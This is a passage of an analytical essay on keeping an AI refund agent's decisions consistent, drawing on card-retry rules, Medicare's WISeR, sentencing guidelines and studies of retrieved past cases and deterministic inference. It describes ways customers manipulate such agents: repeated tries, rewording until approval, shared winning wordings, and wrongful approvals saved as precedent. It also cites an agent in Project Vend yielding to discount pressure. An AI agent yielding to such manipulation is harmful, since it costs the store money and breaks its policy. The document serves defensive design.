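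Matching accounts by payment card, address or device helps, but it misses some accounts, and this matters more when requests take little effort. If the store recognizes 90% of a customer's new accounts, ten accounts give only a 9% chance of a wrong approval, but 100 accounts bring the chance back to 42%. Few people would open 100 accounts by hand for $80, but a program might do it for them. The store can make accounts harder to open by requiring a verified phone number or a card that no other account uses.

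These details can also link people whose requests are unrelated. Roommates share an address and an internet connection, and a family may share a card. If a match leads to automatic refusal, one roommate's rejected claim could block the other's valid one, so a doubtful match should lead to a closer look instead.

A customer can get around a system that detects repeated requests by comparing their text, but not one that uses the order number, which is the same whether the customer writes "refund" or "money back". Where no such number exists, the store could have a second model judge whether two requests ask for the same thing. The customer could then try different wordings until that model treats the request as new.

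The records also affect privacy. For a refund, the store needs to keep little more than the order number, date, decision and reasons, and it can delete them once the customer can no longer return the item or appeal. Recognizing the same person across accounts takes much more personal data. A store that handles few large requests may reasonably decide that occasional abuse is a smaller problem than collecting that data.

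### What should reopen a refusal

A bar on refiling needs a test for new facts. If the AI agent applies the test, the customer can keep trying to pass it. For example, if the agent wrongly accepts an old story as new evidence 10% of the time, and then approves the refund 5% of the time, only one try in 200 succeeds, but each try is still worth 40 cents on average and costs 10 cents. The test works better if ordinary software can apply it, such as by checking for a new delivery scan or a change in the order's status.

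The customer also has to know why the agent refused. Payment cards are a useful analogy, although the automated systems involved aren't the kind of AI agents discussed here. When a bank's system declines a card, the merchant's software often tries again. According to Visa's *New Rules and Fees to Enhance Ecosystem Risk Performance* (2019), many banks used a single code for every refusal. Merchants couldn't easily tell whether the customer was short of money or the card was blocked, so they retried in both cases.

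Visa's solution was to sort the specific reasons for refusal into three groups.

| Why the bank refused | Example | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| It will never approve | Stolen card | Nothing |
| It can't approve now | Insufficient funds | Trying later |
| It can't approve with these details | Wrong expiration date | Correct details |

Banks could use a generic code for no more than 5% of their refusals. Merchants must never resubmit a payment on the same card after a refusal in the first group, according to PayPal's *How to avoid excessive retries penalties*.

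By analogy, an AI agent that refuses a refund could record its reason, such as that the photo was missing or that the return period had ended. It would reopen the first case when the customer sends the photo, and the second only if the customer proves a different delivery date. A customer with a valid claim would know what to send.

A dishonest customer would also know what to lie about. Visa found that some merchants changed other data after a refusal, looking for a version that would get past the bank's controls. It responded by forbidding merchants to change anything except the amount when they resubmit a payment, and by charging a fee for violations. A store can't be that strict, because customers make honest mistakes, but its software can compare the two requests. If a customer first wrote that the item was opened and now writes that it was sealed, an employee should review the claim.

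WISeR does not require resubmissions to include new facts, and the companies must accept an unlimited number of them. When the companies refuse a request, they must explain why in detail and tell the doctor that it can be resubmitted. The doctor can use the explanation to supply a missing document, but can also send the same file again.

### Asking customers about earlier refusals

A store could require customers to disclose any earlier refusal, as American prosecutors must when they apply for a wiretap. A prosecutor who hides a refusal risks serious consequences, but a customer who lies about one risks very little unless the store can check. A store that can check every answer can find earlier refusals without asking.

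Disclosure is more useful when the store can check only some answers. If it catches one false answer in ten and cancels $50 of the customer's store credit each time, lying costs $5 on average, which is more than the $4 the try is worth. The penalty doesn't deter someone with a new account and no credit to lose.

An AI agent making a request for a customer in a new session may not know that the store refused the request in an earlier one. If the store asks about earlier refusals, the agent could answer "no" falsely without lying. The store should therefore ask the customer, who, unlike the agent, has something to lose.

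### Fees and limits on retries

Visa's experience suggests that a limit on automated retries needs enforcement. Its rules used to allow four retries of a refused payment over 16 days, but merchants far exceeded that. In 2019 Visa announced a higher limit of 15 retries in 30 days, with a fee for each additional retry of 10 cents if the merchant and the bank are in the same country and 25 cents if they aren't. Elavon's *Visa system integrity programme update* (2021) describes a stricter rule that, from October 2021, prohibited any retry after certain refusals.

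The fees gave payment companies a reason to act. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, automatically blocks further retries after the 15th if it thinks they are unlikely to succeed, according to its page *Payment blocked due to excessive retries*. Mastercard charges for every online retry that ends in another refusal on the same card within 30 days, according to the bank TD's guidance for merchants (2026).

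A limit of 15 repeat requests would be far too high for the refund agent. Including the first request, it would allow 16 decisions and raise the chance of a wrong approval to 56%. Card payments are different because the customer's bank balance can change from one day to the next, while the facts about a return usually stay the same.

A 10-cent fee would also do little here, because someone who wants $80 will pay it as long as the chance of success is above one in 800. But the fee matters to a merchant whose software retries thousands of payments, and it could deter someone who files thousands of weak refund claims.

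To deter the customer in the example, the store would have to charge more than $4 a try. Charging everyone would be hard on people with valid claims, so it might be better to take a $5 deposit with each repeat request and return it if the agent approves. On average, a customer with a forbidden request would then lose $4.75 to gain $4, while a customer whose valid request has an 80% chance of approval would lose $1 to gain $64. But a customer whom the agent keeps refusing by mistake would lose the deposit as well as the refund, and many people would resent paying to ask for their own money.

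The reviewer can bear the cost of retries instead. In WISeR, the company that reviews a request earns a share of the money Medicare saves if the company refuses it. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the company must cover the cost of every resubmission, gets only one payment per patient for a given treatment, and earns nothing if it reverses the refusal or an appeal overturns it.

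These rules give the company a reason to be accurate the first time, but they can also distort its decisions. The company earns nothing from an approval, which encourages it to refuse. A doctor who keeps resubmitting costs it money, which may encourage it to give in, as the patent office may have done with applicants it expected to return. CMS audits the decisions and reduces payments for inaccurate ones.

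### Caps on what an agent can grant

A store can also limit how much the agent may grant without involving an employee. With a cap of $20, a try with a 5% chance of success is worth only $1 on average. That is still more than 10 cents, and a customer who succeeds in four sessions gets the whole $80. The cap therefore has to apply to the order or the customer, across all sessions.

A limit also has to cover every form of concession. In *Project Vend* (2025), a trial at the AI company Anthropic, an AI agent ran a small shop for employees, many of whom pressed it for discounts. Anthropic added a second agent as the shop's chief executive and required that agent's approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both meant losing all of the revenue from a sale.

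The second agent, which ruled on requests for lenient treatment, refused more than 100 but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same weaknesses. Fixed procedures helped more, such as requiring the shopkeeper agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The models were from 2025 and the customers were partly trying to trick them, so newer agents with ordinary customers may do better. Still, a cap in the software is a better limit than an approver that shares the first agent's weaknesses.

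### The cost of a final refusal

If the store makes the first decision final, the risk of a wrong $80 refund stays at 5%. But if the agent approves only 80% of valid requests, one in five customers with a valid request is wrongly refused and can't ask again. An independent second review of each refusal would cut wrongful refusals from 20% to 4% but raise wrongful approvals from 5% to 9.75%.

Whether that's a good trade depends on who is asking. These are the effects of a second look on 1,000 requests if everyone who is refused asks for one.

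| Valid requests | Valid customers rescued | Extra wrong refunds | Cost of those refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 144 | About 5 | $380 |
| 100 | 16 | About 43 | $3,420 |

Most stores presumably have more honest customers than dishonest ones, so a second look will often be worthwhile. A third is harder to justify, because it would cut wrongful refusals by another 3.2 percentage points but raise wrongful approvals by 4.5.

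These benefits depend on the second review being independent of the first, and a second run of the same model may not be. In a separate task, Ezaki and colleagues had models decide whether to join a group activity. Several models gave the same answer to an identical prompt 78% to 92% of the time, while independent choices would have agreed about half the time. Suppose the refund agent's 20% error rate consists of 15% of valid requests that it always refuses and 5% that it refuses by chance. A second run would then cut wrongful refusals only to about 15.3%. Customers whose requests are always refused need a review by a person, or at least by a model that makes different mistakes.

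Under WISeR, a clinician must confirm that a request doesn't meet Medicare's coverage rules before a refusal goes out. The CMS guide sets no such requirement for approvals. A doctor who resubmits can also ask to discuss the case with a clinician who has expertise in the patient's condition. Reviewing only refusals suits decisions where a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful approval. For large refunds, a store might prefer to have an employee confirm the approvals.

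But the clinician works with the company that refused the request. The American Hospital Association objected that a doctor whose request is refused can only resubmit it or discuss it with that same company, whereas patients in private Medicare Advantage plans can appeal. Under the guide, Medicare's formal appeals become available if the doctor provides the treatment anyway and Medicare then refuses to pay. A doctor or patient who can't risk an unpaid bill therefore can't get an independent review.

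A second chance is also less useful if it comes late. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, cites an April 2026 survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State. It found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued for the program's records, Cohen (2026) describes widespread delays and denials and reports of harm to patients in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. Hanson cautions that the government's letters to the companies don't establish that patients lost necessary care.

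The companies blamed much of the trouble on a rushed start. Neither account separates the effect of the AI from the effects of missing staff and broken portals. Unlimited resubmissions don't help a doctor who is still waiting for the first answer. In February 2026, 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company had agreed to decide within three.

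## Precedent and fixed answers as ways to make decisions agree

Institutions can also reduce the disagreement between decisions, which limits on repeated requests leave in place. Courts do this with precedent, and Congress tried to do it for criminal sentences with detailed rules. A company can show its AI agent past decisions, or set up its software so that the same request always gets the same answer.

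### How precedent works in court

When a US federal appeals court settles a question of law, the trial judges in its region must follow that ruling in later cases. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a definition from legal theory under which a past decision also settles any later case where the winning side's position is no weaker. Suppose an appeals court excused someone who filed three days late after a week in the hospital. Trial judges must then excuse someone who filed two days late after a similar week. But the ruling doesn't settle the case of someone who filed two days late after one night in the hospital, because the shorter delay makes that case stronger and the shorter stay makes it weaker.

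Precedent therefore tends to leave close cases open, and finding the right judge matters most in those cases. If precedent settles 80% of the claims in a court, far fewer plaintiffs have a reason to look for a lenient judge, but a lenient judge is still as valuable as before to plaintiffs with the other 20%.

A trial judge's ruling also doesn't bind other trial judges, even in the same district. If a judge in Dallas rejects a challenge to a federal policy, different plaintiffs can bring the same challenge in Amarillo. An appeals court may eventually settle the question for both judges, but by then an order from Amarillo could have delayed the policy for months. But if trial rulings were binding, a plaintiff who found one friendly judge could decide the question for everyone else.

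Appeals courts in different regions can also disagree. When they do, precedent makes rulings within a region more alike but gives plaintiffs a clearer reason to choose one region over another.

Many cases depend more on facts or discretion than on law. Two judges may disagree about whether a witness is honest, and appeals courts generally defer to the judge who heard the testimony. Opposite decisions on the same evidence can therefore both be upheld, as with the disability judges.

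### Federal sentencing guidelines

Detailed rules can limit discretion more directly than precedent does. Before 1987, federal judges could choose any sentence within wide limits, and appeals courts hardly reviewed their choices. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) describes an earlier experiment in which 50 judges read the same reports on a set of offenders. In one case the harshest judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, while the most lenient chose three years.

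Congress created a commission to write sentencing guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. A judge scores the seriousness of the crime and the offender's criminal record, then finds where the two scores meet in a grid of 258 boxes. Each box gives a range of sentences, with the top about 25% above the bottom. Judges could go outside the range only in limited circumstances, such as when the defendant had helped prosecute someone else and the prosecutor agreed.

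Anderson and colleagues compared judges who worked in the same office and received cases at random. The average sentences of two typical judges differed by 17% (4.9 months) in 1986 and 1987, and by 11% (3.9 months) from 1988 to 1993. The gap shrank less in months than in percentage terms because sentences got longer overall.

The Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, in *United States v. Booker*. Two rulings in 2007, *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, gave judges more freedom to depart from them. Yang (2013) measured the effect in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, using data on more than 600,000 defendants from 2000 to 2009. A judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after the 2007 rulings. In the published version of the study (2014), which covers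 almost 400,000 defendants, the differences between judges also doubled.

Yang's figures measure distance from the average judge, while Anderson and colleagues measured the gap between two judges. If judges' severity follows a normal distribution, the expected gap between two of them is about 1.13 (2/√π) times the standard deviation. Converting Yang's figures this way gives the following comparison.

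| Period | Status of the guidelines | Expected gap between two judges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–87 | Not yet in force | 4.9 months | Anderson and colleagues |
| 1988–93 | Binding | 3.9 months | Anderson and colleagues |
| 2000 until *Booker* | Binding | About 2.9 months | Yang, converted |
| After the 2007 rulings | Advisory | About 6.0 months | Yang, converted |

The two studies used different samples and methods, so the table doesn't prove that judges disagreed more under advisory guidelines than before guidelines existed. But both studies suggest that binding rules reduced the gap without closing it. Congress also began passing mandatory minimum sentences in the mid-1980s, which may explain part of the early drop.

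Merchant (2025) found a similar pattern when comparing federal sentences with and without guidelines for the same offenses and similar offenders. Sentences without guidelines varied more and tended to be harsher. Even after adjusting for severity, some parents convicted of child endangerment received two years in prison and others fifteen.

Binding rules can also move discretion to someone else. Yang found that prosecutors seemed to decide whether to use charges with mandatory minimums depending on the judge, possibly by replacing the original charges. A prosecutor who can't switch away from a lenient judge can still limit that judge's leniency by bringing a charge with a mandatory minimum.

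Making decisions agree can make them worse if the rule leaves out something important. For years the commission told judges in its guidelines to give little weight to background factors such as a traumatic upbringing or untreated mental illness, according to Meixner (2026), in *The New Lawlessness in Sentencing*. It removed this guidance in 2025. Judges can now give more weight to a defendant's history, but they are also freer to disagree about it. Most judges seem to prefer that freedom. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of federal trial judges favored the advisory guidelines and 3% favored the earlier mandatory ones.

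### Showing an AI model past decisions

A company can give its AI agent past decisions along with the written policy, hoping that similar requests will get similar answers. Yao and colleagues tested how this affects models, using nine paraphrased policies from Airbnb, Apple, Southwest Airlines and five other organizations. They wrote 310 refund, warranty and claim requests and kept 65 close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in one to three of four tries.

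Each request also had near-copies with a few facts changed. Three clearly deserved approval under the policy, and three clearly deserved denial. The model saw one of these sets of three, presented as past cases, before deciding the original request. The past cases were labeled APPROVE, labeled DENY or left unlabeled.

In one example, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after about ten minutes. DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six tries when it saw no past cases. In other tries, it saw three past cases that deserved denial, including one where the shower head sprayed a little to one side. It denied the refund every time when all three were labeled DENY, and approved it every time when the same three were labeled APPROVE.

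Across the 65 requests, DeepSeek approved the following shares.

| What the three past cases deserved | Labeled APPROVE | No label | Labeled DENY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 40.0% | 34.6% | 6.4% |
| Denial | 76.7% | 58.5% | 32.1% |

Changing the labels from DENY to APPROVE raised approvals by 39.1 percentage points on average. DeepSeek approved 51.5% of the requests when it saw no past cases.

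These results partly fit the legal definition of precedent. A company that has refused a stronger request should also refuse a weaker one, and DeepSeek approved only 6.4% of requests in that situation. A company that has approved a weaker request should also approve a stronger one, and DeepSeek approved 76.7% of those. Correct labels did not settle the close call either way, and the approval rates were then much closer, at 40.0% and 32.1%. So a store that wants its agent to treat close calls alike probably needs past decisions on close calls as well as easy cases.

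The labels also mattered much less when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. In those cases, changing the labels moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 6.3 points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the labels, but Yao and colleagues detected no positive effect in the largest models they tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In one set of cases, Sol moved slightly away from the labels. Models that don't follow the labels protect a company from mistakes in its records, but the company also can't count on past decisions to make them consistent.

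Without labels, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing past cases that deserved approval than after seeing ones that deserved denial, with differences of 13 to 41 points. The facts of the past cases thus had the opposite effect from what a company might expect. A shower that goes cold after ten minutes may seem minor next to a rental with no running water. The stronger cases may also have made it clearer what the request lacked.

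Evidence that past cases improve decisions is mixed. Chen and Zhang, cited by Yao and colleagues, found that past decisions usually matched a community's judgments better than general rules did. But in Yao and colleagues' own experiment, three people judged some of the requests, and Sol agreed with their consensus 94.9% of the time without past cases. When a keyword search supplied correctly labeled cases, Sol's agreement fell by 15.4 points and Opus's by 19.7. People's consensus on a close call isn't necessarily the only reasonable answer, but a capable model with a clear policy may do better without examples.

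### How a wrong approval can spread

Yao and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong records by reversing every recorded decision. When a keyword search chose the past cases, DeepSeek's approvals moved 24.9 points toward the reversed labels. The shift was still 15.6 points when the records contained no near-copies of the request.

Warning the model helped only partly. In a separate run, changing the labels moved approvals by 39.0 points without a warning. The effect fell to 21.8 points with a warning that past decisions might be wrong and that the model should follow the written criteria, and to 29.1 points with an instruction not to rely on past decisions at all.

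In this experiment the researchers put the wrong decisions into the records, but a customer with a weak claim could add one by asking repeatedly until the agent approves it. If the store saves that approval as a past case, a model like DeepSeek becomes more likely to approve the next similar request, whoever makes it, and that approval is saved as well.

Saving only the final outcome makes this worse. If a customer gets nineteen refusals and then an approval, the record shows only the approval, which looks like a clear precedent. The store should keep the refusals too, and have an employee check an approval before the agent can use it as an example. Courts have a stronger safeguard. An appeals court normally hears both sides and has three judges decide before it sets a binding precedent, while a store's agent usually hears only from the customer.

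### Making a model repeat its answer

A company can also try to make the model itself give the same answer every time. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines inference as deterministic if, for a fixed model and setup, two requests with the same text and the same starting state of the random number generator always produce exactly the same token scores and answer, whatever other requests the server is handling. The company also has to fix the seed that sets this starting state. If the software picks a new seed for every chat session, a customer can still get another chance at a different answer by opening a new session.

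Fixing the seed isn't enough, because the tiny rounding differences described earlier still depend on which requests the server processes together. Engineers can remove these differences by making the server always add numbers in the same order, but this is slower. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers from a small model this way, but it reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The team behind SGLang, a program for running models, later got the reduction down to about 34%.

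Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, reduced the slowdown further with a different method. Their system processes each prompt alone, then fills every later batch up to the same size, so the number of other requests no longer affects the arithmetic. It handled 15% to 324% more work than the fixed-order methods they compared it with. They don't promise identical answers on different hardware or after a software update.

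Existing deterministic modes don't always produce identical scores. Qin and colleagues tested four setups of two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang. With one small model, three of the four setups produced identical scores in every test. With another model, all four produced some differences, though a tiny difference in scores doesn't necessarily change the answer. Their own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

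Companies that rent a model have less control over whether its outputs are identical from run to run than those that run one on their own servers. OpenAI's developer page *Create chat completion* marks the seed setting as deprecated and says that "Determinism is not guaranteed". Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any temperature except the default, and that a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. Deterministic inference is feasible, but in January 2026 *LLM-42* described it as largely confined to debugging and verification.

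Most stores could more easily save the agent's first answer and return it whenever the same text arrives. This works with a rented model, and the saved answer stays the same if the store changes models. A store could also run the agent several times and take the majority answer, which reduces variation without removing it.

### Why rewording still works

Deterministic inference guarantees the same answer only for identical text, so a customer can still try to get a different answer by adding "please" or describing the problem in another order. In the earlier test of reworded requests, lowering the temperature made one model's verdicts depend more on the wording.

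If the refund agent that wrongly approves 5% of forbidden requests were made deterministic, it might refuse a particular request in 95 of 100 wordings and approve it in the other five. A customer who doesn't know which wordings work can try them one by one. If the answers to different wordings are unrelated, 20 wordings give a 64% chance of at least one approval, the same as asking the original agent 20 times. Similar wordings will often get the same answer, so a real customer would probably need more tries.

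Saving answers by the exact text of the request has the same weakness. The store could instead reduce each request to a few facts, such as the type of item, the number of days since delivery and whether the customer opened it. It would then save one decision for each combination, much as the sentencing guidelines give one range for each box in the grid. The customer's wording could still affect which facts the software records, so the store should take them from its own records where it can. A person would need to review any request with unusual facts.

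### When one mistake works for everyone

Qin and colleagues point out that a deterministic system can still give wrong answers. A consistent mistake can also cost a store more than a random one, because customers can tell each other about it.

Suppose 1,000 customers each want an $80 refund that the store's policy forbids, and the store allows one try per order. If its AI agent approves 5% of these requests at random, about 50 customers succeed and the store loses about $4,000. If instead the agent is deterministic, a few people may find a wording that it always approves and post it online. The other customers can then copy it, and the store could lose up to $80,000. The limit of one try doesn't help, because the wording works the first time.

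This is close to the worst case. An agent normally sees the order details along with the customer's message, so its input differs between orders even when customers copy the same message. A wording that works for a pair of shoes may fail for a laptop, but some wordings will probably work for many orders, and customers can share those.

A wrongful refusal is just as persistent if it becomes the fixed answer. An honest customer may get past it by rewording the request, but not if the store treats rewording as a sign of abuse.

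A mistake that an agent repeats every time is easier to repair once the store knows about it. An employee can run the request again, see the same wrong answer and correct it for everyone. If the agent's answers vary randomly, the employee might get the right answer when testing the request and conclude that nothing is wrong. A store could catch repeated mistakes early by watching for a sudden rise in approved requests with similar wording.
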